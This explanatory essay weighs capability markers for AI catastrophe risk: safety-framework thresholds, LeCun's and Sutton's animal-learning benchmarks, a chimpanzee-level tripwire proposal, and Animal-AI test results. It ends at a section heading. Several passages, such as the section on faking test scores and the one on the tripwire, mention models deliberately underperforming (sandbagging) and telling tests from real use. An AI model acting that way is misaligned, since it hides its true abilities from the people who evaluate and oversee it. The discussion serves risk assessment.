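# Which AI capabilities should trigger serious concern: animal-level learning and the alternatives

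## What is a capability marker, and what makes a good one?

Some researchers would take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously only once an AI system learns new things about as well as a cat does. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, asked for at least a hint of a design "smarter than a house cat" first, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. Others, including several of the companies that build the most powerful systems, would take the danger seriously once AI can help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or speed up its own development.

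A capability marker is an observable AI ability, or a measurement, that someone puts forward as a reason to start worrying, preparing or acting. A threshold is the level of a marker at which a stated response should follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from the safety policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The marker is how much a model helps people to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the response is stronger safeguards.

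Companies apply such thresholds to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds based on risk itself, the model's capabilities, and the amount of computation used to train it. Risk is the main concern, but estimating it requires putting numbers on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most developers use capability as a stand-in for risk.

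The largest danger in question is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) discusses. It excludes a terrible war from which humanity recovers. Many official thresholds concern much smaller disasters. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A model could cross that threshold and still be far from able to end civilization.

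Markers also suit some kinds of existential risk better than others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture, an abrupt event caused by a superintelligent system, with harm that accumulates gradually. An abrupt event plausibly needs some new ability that people could watch for, while gradual harm may never depend on any single new ability.

### Believing, preparing and restricting

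A marker can trigger three responses, and an argument about markers goes nowhere until both sides say which one they mean.

Believing that the risk is real means taking the possibility seriously enough to think about it and keep looking at the evidence, which takes little effort. Preparing takes money and work, because it involves safety research, better tests, tighter security around the models, and laws drafted in advance. Restricting development has the greatest downside, because it holds back useful products along with dangerous ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's framework includes both preparation and restriction. At its "High" level, the company must have safeguards and security controls in place, and at "Critical", it must halt further development until those measures meet a stricter standard.

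It would be odd to demand the same evidence for believing in a risk, preparing for it and imposing strict requirements. People buy smoke alarms without having seen smoke, but they need more evidence than that to evacuate a building. Bengio and colleagues describe the difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) proposes writing the policy now and tying it to capability milestones, so that strict requirements take effect automatically if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Someone still has to believe in the risk and prepare for it before such a policy can exist.

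### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Frontier models acquire their abilities through training rather than being programmed with them by hand. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, mostly text for a language model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. After each wrong prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, and the model builds up broad knowledge and skill. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers or actions, and training makes those that score well more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs correctly. Because abilities emerge from this process, developers have to test to find out what a model can do, which is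 why the choice of marker matters so much.

Tests can measure a model's capabilities or its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried. Propensities are the model's behavioral tendencies. For example, a model may be able to teach someone how to make a bioweapon but refuse to do it.

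Models with similar general ability can differ widely in how safely they act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on ordinary tasks and MobileAgent 3.5 scored 52.8%. When they took a relevant action at a safety-critical moment, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a safe one 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 only 31.4%. Across all eight models, the correlation between general ability and safe choice was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from only eight models, and the contrast between those two is better evidence. *PropensityBench* (2025), using different tests, found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general rating and its safety.

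Nearly all the markers in this dispute measure capability, so they can show that a harm has become possible but not whether a person, or the model itself, will cause it. Jackson and colleagues accordingly treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Capability is still worth watching because a model that can't carry out an attack won't do so whatever its tendencies, while good behavior in a test may not carry over to other settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answer to a short hypothetical in a questionnaire is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with tools, company email and a file system. They also expect tendencies to matter more over time, as fewer dangerous acts remain beyond models' abilities.

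### Five tests of a good marker

A good marker corresponds to a route to harm, appears early enough to act on, can be measured, is hard to fake, and is agreed on in advance by the people who will have to respond to it.

A threat model sets out the route to harm step by step, including what AI would contribute. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a cybersecurity case in which a software developer employed at a critical infrastructure site decides to attack it with an AI system's help. General programming skill is a poor marker here, because the insider already has it. So is skill at scouting the target from outside. The insider's prospects would change if the AI could provide malicious code that moves from machine to machine inside the network without standard security software detecting it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from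 an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, calls such abilities "bottlenecks", meaning that their absence currently keeps an attacker from causing severe harm. General test scores can also understate danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might score poorly on general tests and still be dangerous in one area.

Timing is harder to judge. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes finding early warning signs by asking experts which advances a feared outcome depends on and graphing the dependencies. The advances to watch are those that unlock many others or that all later ones depend on. In a trial based on interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested three candidates for human-level AI. One was flexible memory, which they thought might unlock continual learning.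 They drew the graph themselves and call it far from definitive. They also concede that the method assumes a time lag between a warning sign and the advances that follow. If one advance sets off the rest within months, the warning leaves no time to act.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, published a list of AI canaries in 2020. It included self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors, and a program able to hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. He expected that once one of these was achieved, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, which reprints the article with a critic's comments, objects that an AI doctor needs such broad intelligence that human-level AI would already be close, and preparing for it might take many years. The objection seems right for the doctor. A marker that appears just before the danger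 is good evidence of it but gives little time to prepare. As for dialogue, Bengio and colleagues now list fluent conversation in many languages among the things most experts agree AI can do.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for definitions specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Current thresholds often fall short of this. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The phrase identifies the right worry about biological weapons but gives no number. A threshold with a number also needs a way to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits Anthropic with a fairly precise figure for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, but notes that the company does not indicate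 how it will measure that acceleration.

Faking can make a score too high or too low. A model may score too high because the test questions were in its training data or because a multiple-choice format let it find the answer by a shortcut. It may score too low because it refused to answer, the testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities, or it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores that are too low are the worse problem for someone who wants a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

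The last test of a good marker is whether experts agreed on it in advance. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold while they design the evaluation, because a dispute then does far less damage than one after the results are in, when a release may depend on the answer. A marker chosen afterwards is also easy to move, since anyone who dislikes the result can say that the real danger sign is something else. But a fixed marker can become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of the computation spent on pretraining, an early basis for deciding which models a regulation covers. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and measures of training computation don't capture that extra work. A sensible agreement therefore includes a procedure for revising the threshold, which the parties settle before anyone knows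 whom a revision would favor.

Few markers will do well on all five. An automated quiz is quick and gives a clear number, but it is very different from a real attack. Having novices rehearse a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, is much closer to the real harm but takes much longer.

### What a missing marker tells you

If a marker has not appeared, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate exactly how much that should reassure us once the inputs are fixed. The inputs here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

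Say the probability that danger is near starts at 10%. The marker appears in 80% of the cases where danger is near and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Picture 1,000 possible situations, 100 of them dangerous and 900 safe. The marker appears in 80 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones, 260 in all, so the probability of danger once the marker has appeared is 80/260, or about 31%. It fails to appear in 20 dangerous situations and 720 safe ones. The probability of danger without it is 20/740, about 2.7%. As a formula:

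P(danger | no marker) = P(no marker | danger) × P(danger) / P(no marker) = 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027

If the marker appeared in only 30% of dangerous cases, with everything else unchanged, it would be absent from 70 dangerous cases and 720 safe ones. The probability of danger when the marker is absent would then be 70/790, or about 9%, so its absence would lower the estimate by about one percentage point.

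| Marker | Appears when danger is near | Appears when it isn't | Danger if seen | Danger if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually comes with danger | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Often missing from dangerous cases | 30% | 20% | 14% | 8.9% |
| Often missing, but no false alarms | 30% | 0% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Usually comes with danger, but testers miss it half the time | 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |

The third row shows the limits of a marker that sounds impressive. Seeing it would settle the matter, but not seeing it would tell you very little. The marker in the bottom row is as good as the one in the top row, but the test misses it half the time, so a negative result is much less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues likewise point out that finding no risk in testing does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

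The starting probability also matters, so two people can agree on how much evidence a marker provides and still disagree about whether to prepare. Someone who started at 50% would drop to 20% if the marker in the top row were absent, but only to 47% if the one in the second row were absent.

So the absence of a marker is reassuring only if dangerous systems rarely lack it. Anyone who waits for AI that learns like an animal before becoming concerned is assuming that the figure in the first column is high, meaning that a system able to cause a catastrophe would almost certainly have that kind of learning. People who watch for AI that can help with weapons or automate AI research think a system could cause a catastrophe without it.

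## Why would anyone wait for AI to learn as well as an animal?

### LeCun's house cat

LeCun made his remark about the house cat on X in May 2024, Slashdot reported, in reply to a departing OpenAI researcher who had said it was urgent to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reprints more of the reply, in which LeCun wrote that this urgency showed "an extremely distorted view of reality". He compared it to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling airliners that carry hundreds of people over oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Making those jets safe would have been difficult before anyone had invented the turbojet.

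The comparison is about the order of engineering work. Engineers make a machine safe by learning how it fails, and they can't learn much about that without a design. On this reading, safety researchers would have something to work on once AI could learn as well as a cat. That is a fair point about detailed safety engineering, but a weaker one about whether to take a danger seriously, because someone in 1925 could have worked out that a plane carrying hundreds of people might kill hundreds if it crashed.

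LeCun chose the cat because it can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and do some reasoning, he said in an interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). He thought it did these things much better than the biggest language models. He also compared their sizes. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, reportedly had eight parts with 220 billion adjustable values each, or 1.76 trillion. If size determined intelligence, GPT-4 should have been about as smart as a cat, so LeCun concluded that "we are missing something conceptually big". Language Log objects that a connection between living neurons is far more complicated than one number in a model, and that cats can't summarize the news. The first objection undermines the size comparison, since GPT-4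 may have been smaller than a cat's brain in the ways that matter.

LeCun thinks the missing piece is a "world model", which he describes to James Manyika, a Google executive, in a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. A world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a good world model can plan, even in a situation it has never met, by choosing a goal, trying out sequences of actions in the model, and picking one that reaches the goal. LeCun says that developers of a pure language model have to cover every situation in training. People can ask endless different questions, so some will always fall outside the training, and a system that seemed brilliant will suddenly produce nonsense.

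LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised a reported $1 billion in its first round, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). He still uses the cat comparison. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that machines can't do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. His evidence was that nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. In a lecture that April, he argued that systems that manipulate language well "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul in October, he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old does without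 training, according to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

At the same event, he conceded that today's AI does more than replay knowledge people have accumulated in two fields, mathematics and software development. The remark appears in a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His conversation with Manyika suggests that these fields differ because a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can build a system that grades its own attempts. Software is a large exception in an argument about danger because AI agents act mostly through software.

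LeCun probably wouldn't start worrying once a system matched a cat. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, he blamed leaky test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, arguing that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that no all-powerful AI will appear suddenly, because progress comes gradually in many fields. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he tells Manyika that "we will still be their boss". On X he has called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk.

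Of these reasons, only the claim that current AI isn't smart enough would no longer apply once AI reached the level of a cat. Someone who cites LeCun as a reason to wait until then to start worrying is using his benchmark but ignoring the rest of his view.

### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language "a small veneer on the surface".

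Sutton's reason is that people and squirrels share the same basic ways of learning. An animal predicts what will happen and sees whether it was right, or it tries something and finds out what follows. Nobody gives it examples of the correct muscle movements. Squirrels learn without school, and he regards school as a late and unusual addition to human learning.

Patel objected that no animal has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, so we need to explain what sets people apart. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve on them a little. Sutton accepted this account but still called it a small addition to trial and error. This cultural learning may be a small share of intelligence, but it made people far more dangerous than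 squirrels by allowing them to build nuclear weapons.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with an investment firm, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put skilled use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which is more than a veneer. His main complaint was that language models stop learning when developers release them, because the strengths of their internal connections no longer change. His interviewers pointed out that AI assistants remember details about their users and pick up information within a conversation. Javed replied that this information changes the model's input but not the model itself. He allowed a partial exception for the programming tool Cursor, whose developers update its autocomplete model with batches of data from many users.

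The obstacle to learning from one user at a time is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole model on a single new example damages what the model already knew. Sutton considers this "totally curable". He would give each connection its own learning speed, so that most connections barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding units with random settings, so that the network doesn't run out of variety, and let training determine which ones help. He hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within a couple of years.

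LeCun and Sutton both run companies that will do well if language models turn out to be inadequate, so neither is a neutral judge of what those models lack. Both are also trying to build AI that learns as well as an animal, the capability whose absence is supposed to be reassuring. According to The Next Web, LeCun says AMI's video models can already spot physically impossible events on screen. Sutton thinks his goal is "within reach". If either is right, animal-level learning may arrive soon.

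Sutton doesn't offer the squirrel as a reason to stay calm, either. He told Patel that "succession" to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable, and gave four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

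He encourages people to see this as an achievement, and in 2026 he rejected the suggestion that humans would become irrelevant. But the last step of his argument contradicts LeCun. Both think today's systems lack what animals have, but they disagree about who would be in charge if machines acquired it.

### Three claims about the same marker

"Wait until AI learns like an animal" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would support or refute them differs.

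Waiting for animal-level learning can mean believing that no AI could threaten humanity without it. This is the boldest claim, and one convincing route to catastrophe that didn't need such learning would refute it. Even if the claim were true, the arrival of animal-level learning wouldn't prove that AI had become dangerous, since an AI might learn as well as a squirrel without threatening humanity.

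It can also mean that animal-level learning should be a tripwire, a level at which everyone has agreed to stop or change course. A tripwire can serve its purpose even if animal-level AI isn't dangerous, as long as AI reaches that level early enough for people to respond before it becomes dangerous.

Animal-level learning can also be treated as a sign that human-level AI is close, as in Sutton's squirrel example. LeCun's comment that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity is closer to treating animal-level learning as a necessary condition, though his jet comparison is about when to start work on control.

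People who see animal-level learning as a sign of dangerous AI can easily start treating it as a necessary condition. They reason that AI can't do what a cat does, so it is far from human level and therefore can't be dangerous. That conclusion also requires that only AI with the full range of human abilities could cause a catastrophe, which the cat and squirrel examples don't support.

### Why a poor learner might be harmless

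The best case for the necessary condition starts from what a takeover would involve. Neither LeCun nor Sutton sets it out in steps, but their views supply most of the material:

1. To take control from people who resist, an AI would have to keep succeeding as they changed their defenses.
2. People under attack would do things that the AI had not met in training.
3. An agent that can't learn quickly in new situations can't outmaneuver opponents who can.
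4. Today's AI learns in new situations less well than a cat, while people learn better than cats.
5. So today's AI can't take control from people who resist.

The third premise needs the most care. LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess. The gadget learns nothing during the game, while its human opponent may learn a great deal, but the gadget wins because it can search through more moves. A defender of the argument can reply that chess has fixed rules, whereas people fighting for survival would change the rules. Sutton makes a similar distinction in the Sequoia Capital interview. In games and mathematics, he says, developers already know what each move does, and the unsolved problem is to learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Javed qualified this by saying that the field lacks planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself.

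So the premise is plausible for a long struggle in the physical world but doubtful for a short one in a setting with stable rules, such as a computer network. The conclusion also applies only to an AI that acts against people's resistance, not to a person who uses AI to do harm or to an attack that succeeds before anyone can respond.

A companion argument explains why impressive results shouldn't change anyone's mind:

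1. A language model's skill comes from its training, and its connections don't change while people use it.
2. Stored skill works only in situations enough like those in the training.
3. The world always produces other situations.
4. So exam results and other displays of stored skill don't show that a system could cope in the world at large.

Sutton and Javed call the third premise the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds, so whatever a mind knows is a rough approximation that it must keep correcting. As an example of real adaptability, Javed cites people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

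The argument is weakest on how much a system can do with the skills it already has. Patel noted that a model working on a hard math problem will sometimes detect that its approach is wrong and switch to another. Sutton doesn't count this as learning, because nothing in the model changes afterwards. That may be the right way to use the word, but it makes little difference to the victim of a cyberattack whether the attacker's connections changed when it found another way in. The argument is good evidence that exam scores overstate what AI can do, but it doesn't show that a system needs to learn like an animal to do serious damage.

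### The argument from evolution

The case for treating animal-level learning as a sign that human-level AI is near rests largely on how long different abilities took to evolve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in his 1990 essay "Elephants Don't Play Chess". Most of evolutionary time went into developing the abilities to perceive surroundings, move about and stay alive. Language and expert reasoning came very late and developed very fast, so Brooks inferred that they must be fairly simple once the rest is in place.

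Hans Moravec, another roboticist, used the same history to explain why some things that are hard for people are easy for computers. Seeing and walking feel effortless to us because evolution has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is new and we aren't very good at it. Sutton appealed to this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, in both interviews.

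As premises and conclusions:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce animal competence than to get from there to humans.
2. The time evolution took is a rough guide to how hard each stage is to engineer.
3. So most of the work lies in reaching animal competence, and AI that lacks it is still far from human level.
4. And once AI has it, human-level AI should follow soon.

People who want to wait tend to quote the third line of the argument, but the fourth follows from the same premises. If the argument is right, waiting until an AI learns as well as an animal means getting the warning very late.

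Some rough arithmetic shows how late. Animals appeared about 600 million years ago. The last common ancestor of humans and cats lived about 90 million years ago, and that of humans and chimpanzees about 6 million. AI research is about 70 years old. Suppose an AI reached one of these ancestors' levels today, and the remaining work took the same proportion of time as it did in evolution:

time left = time so far × (evolution's time from the ancestor to us / evolution's time to the ancestor)

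For the ancestor we share with cats, that is 70 × 90/510, or about 12 years. For the one we share with chimpanzees, it is 70 × 6/594, or about eight months.

These figures are too unreliable to plan around. The common ancestor of cats and humans wasn't a cat, and evolution has no goal of producing engineers, so some of the delay may have occurred because being clever brought no advantage. The same formula would give centuries of warning for a bee, whose line split from ours early in the history of animals. However, the short warning and the claim that AI is far away both rely on evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty, so rejecting the first on these grounds also weakens the case for the second.

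The warning time could be even shorter because AI developers are working in a different order from evolution, which added language and mathematics to creatures that already learned well. AI companies already have systems that write fluently and prove theorems, and are now looking for a way to build animal-level learning. If they find it, they won't need another few million years, or even another 12 years, to develop the rest. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, as Sutton observed to Patel, but developers could copy everything one digital learner knows to the next.

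Javed doubts that developers could simply apply Oak Lab's methods to an existing language model, and expects that they would have to train a new one from scratch. He also expects the new systems to perform worse than current ones at first. This might leave some time after the marker appears, but that is a poor reason to put off preparing until then. Someone who believes the argument from evolution should want the safety research, the security and the laws ready before AI reaches the level of a cat.

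### A tripwire at chimpanzee level

Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, has proposed that developers stop training an AI system when it reaches "chimpanzee level". A developer would increase the system's training data or computing power in small steps and test it on a fixed set of tasks after each one. The developer would run the tests on separate copies so that the main system had no memory of them. If scores began to climb steeply, the developer would slow down and test more often.

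Tyre saw a second use for the same tests. If everyone had agreed on them beforehand, a chimpanzee-level score at any company could work like a fire alarm. A fire alarm works partly by letting each person know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. A score everyone recognized might make it equally acceptable to stop and pool resources on safety.

This idea is more cautious than waiting until AI can learn as well as a cat before thinking about the risk, because someone has to write the tests and get others to agree on them well in advance.

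Tyre raised most of the difficulties himself. One was that early general AI might be good at sophisticated kinds of reasoning that people have no name for, but weak on much of what the tests measure. It could then become dangerous while still scoring below a chimpanzee. He found this a little surprising, since developers would presumably train the system to do well on the tests, but he didn't rule it out. Today's models can prove theorems but do badly at household chores, which makes the worry look stronger than his doubts about it.

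He also worried that a system might deliberately do badly on tests. He tentatively answered that a chimpanzee probably isn't clever enough to realize that people are testing it, and that a system's first attempts at deception would be as obvious as a small child's. This answer holds only if the ability to deceive arrives along with general intelligence and not before it. Language models don't learn the way a chimpanzee does, but Bengio and colleagues report that the models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

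The alarm might fail for social reasons as well. A chimpanzee-level score could start a race to human level. People would have to agree very strongly on the tests, and the tests would have to rule out a repeat of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Tyre wondered whether measuring danger directly would be better. He also admitted that he didn't know what "chimpanzee level" would mean for a machine, so a developer has no list of tasks or passing score to use.

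## How does AI do on tests built for animals?

Tyre had no list of tasks that would define "chimpanzee level", but psychologists have been devising problems for animals for over a century. In 2019, a group of psychologists and AI researchers released simulated versions of those problems for AI systems to attempt. These are animal-comparison tests, which compare an AI system's learning or problem-solving with that of an animal species. If "wait until AI learns like a cat" ever gets a definite meaning, it will probably come from tests like these.

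### From the animal laboratory to the simulator

A chick a few days old can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, an ability called object permanence. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how psychologists test for it. Young chicks become attached to an object, so the experimenter uses that object as the reward and briefly moves it out of view. The pen may contain two screens, one too small to hide the object. A chick that has worked out where the object must be will go to the larger screen, while one searching at random will try either.

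*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) gives three rules for designing such an experiment. The animal must already have the abilities the task takes for granted, such as moving around, recognizing shapes and wanting the reward. Success must also require the skill the experimenter wants to measure. The experimenter must remove or control for every other clue, such as a smell that leads to the food. Experimenters often count only an animal's first encounter with a problem, because practice might teach it a routine that works without the skill.

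In the simulated version, a ball in a square arena takes the animal's place. This agent can roll forward or backward and turn, sees through a single camera, and senses its own speed. The experimenter builds each problem out of walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and balls of "food". In a real laboratory, someone might put a screen in front of the animal while moving the food. Here the experimenter turns off the lights by sending the agent a black image. A later article from the same project, also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*, includes a task in which the agent first sees food in the middle of a deadly red zone. The lights then go out while the food rolls behind a wall on the left, and the agent has to work out where it went.

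Other laboratory procedures need similar substitutes. To find out which of two rewards an animal prefers, an experimenter can end the trial as soon as it picks one. The simulated agent instead starts on a raised platform. It can roll off either side but can't climb back up, so it can't change its choice.

Animals in laboratory tests are motivated by hunger, but an AI agent has no appetite, so the designers gave it points. Green and yellow food both add points, but green food ends the trial and yellow food usually doesn't. Red balls and red floor subtract points and end the trial. The agent also loses 1/T of a point at every step, where T is the number of steps allowed, so it loses one full point if it uses all the time. It passes if its final total is above a set mark. The agent has no early life in which to learn about walls and ramps, so its developers first train it in a practice arena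 with the same kinds of objects.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

The organizers wrote 300 tasks with three variations each, 900 tests in all, and arranged them in ten levels. The first level involves finding food in an open arena. The next four cover choosing the better reward, getting around obstacles, avoiding danger, and reasoning about space. The two after that repeat earlier problems with changed colors or with the lights going off. The last three involve object permanence, comparing quantities, and using objects as tools.

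Sixty teams spent four months training agents for a competition in 2019. They could build any practice arena they liked, but they never saw the tests. The secrecy mattered because AI agents often do well only on problems very similar to the ones they trained on. For example, Beyret and colleagues trained an agent on small two-by-two mazes. It solved 99% of such mazes, but only 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones. Another agent, which had practiced among randomly placed walls and had never seen a maze, solved 39% of the circular mazes, almost as many as the agent trained on mazes.

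The Animal-AI Olympics website lists the results by type of task, with examples of the animal studies that inspired each type. The best entry varies from one type to another.

| Task | Best entry | Average of top ten | Animals in the example studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-maze: choose between two visible rewards | 61 of 69 (88%) | 76% | Cattle, red deer |
| T-maze: the arms can't both be seen at once | 9 of 9 (100%) | 66% | Nematode worms |
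| Radial maze: visit several arms | 16 of 27 (59%) | 29% | Two species of shore fish |
| Escape from an enclosure | 9 of 18 (50%) | 27% | Cats, dogs, chicks |
| Quantity: choose the area with more food | 45 of 90 (50%) | 43% | Primates |
| Detour: go around a barrier | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12% | Dingoes |
| Object permanence | 23 of 90 (26%) | 9% | Chicks, primates |
| Tool use | 10 of 90 (11%) | 2% | Apes, monkeys, pigeons |

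The agents did well when they could see the food and roll straight to it, but badly when they had to move away from it first, remember where it had gone, or push something to get it.

The middling scores are harder to interpret. For comparison, Crosby and colleagues wrote a simple program that added up the colors on the left and right of the image, then steered toward food and away from danger. It failed every detour test, as they expected, but passed 41% of the quantity tests, about the same as the average for the entries that beat it overall. More food on one side usually means more food-colored pixels there, so an agent can often pick the larger amount without comparing numbers. Anyone who saw only the 43% in the table might have mistaken it for evidence of a primitive ability to count.

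On tasks involving gravity, those entries averaged 31%, below the simple program's 41%. Many agents failed to recognize food in the upper half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. A hungry cat would not make this mistake, which has little to do with understanding gravity.

Halfway through the competition, Beyret and colleagues reported that the best AI scored around 40% and humans scored close to 100%. The human figure looks too high, at least for children. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) had children aged 6 to 10 play 40 of the tests online. The 52 children in the analysis earned an average of 61% of the available points, compared with 34% for 30 of the competition's agents. These are percentages of points, not of tests passed, and a perfect score is impossible because players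 lose points as time passes. Even so, the average child scored below the average pass mark.

The children and the agents did about equally well at finding food and choosing between rewards. The children did significantly better on the other eight levels, although they had twice as long for each test. Both groups did poorly on tool use, which is odd because some animals have solved real versions of all those problems, and few people would conclude that a crow understands tools better than a ten-year-old. Part of the difficulty probably comes from steering a ball around a screen. The children's results grouped by video game experience rather than age, which also suggests that the tests measured gaming skill as well as reasoning.

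Better learning methods didn't quickly close the gap. The later *Animal-AI Environment* article tested Dreamer-v3, which had achieved leading results in the video game Minecraft. The agent trained on one variation of each of the 300 tasks, an advantage the original competitors never had. It would still have finished only 25th in their competition, two places above a program with hand-written rules.

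### Language models in the arena

Those agents were small systems that learned to act by reinforcement learning. A language model starts with far more knowledge. It has read descriptions of walls, ramps and hidden food, though it may never have had to navigate among them. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put three language models that could also process images into the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google).

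At each turn, the model received a picture of the arena, its remaining points, and a record of what it had seen and done in that test. It replied with short commands. "Go" moved the ball, "Turn" rotated it, and "Think" let the model reason in words before acting. The instructions explained the rules, the objects and some useful distances and angles. Mecattaf and colleagues used the 40 tests the children had played, four from each level, and ran each model three times on each test, for 12 trials per level. They compared the results with those of 59 children, including the seven that the earlier analysis had left out, and the ten best competition agents.

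The models completed some tests on the first two levels and had occasional successes on levels five, six and eight. They never did better than the top competition agents, and the children beat them convincingly overall. On four levels, the models' scores fell within the children's range, but only because some children also did very badly. With 12 trials, a single success changes a model's score on a level by about eight percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

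Mecattaf and colleagues then showed the models a worked example, with pictures and commands, before testing them on the first three levels. This was meant to match the two-minute video the children had watched. It made no notable difference overall. GPT-4o improved on levels two and three, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude improved on level two but got worse on level one.

The setup put the models at a disadvantage. Each model saw only one picture after its whole command had finished, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss food at 90 degrees. A model could send at most 30 sets of commands per test, whereas the children and the competition agents could adjust their movements continuously. The models often lined up with the food almost correctly, rolled past it, and had to turn around. They also started each test with no memory of the others, while the children could improve over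 all 40.

The study is decent evidence that these models couldn't use their book knowledge to move competently with this interface, but weaker evidence that they didn't understand that hidden objects still exist. All three models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how the much more capable models of late 2026 would do.

### A contest with real mice

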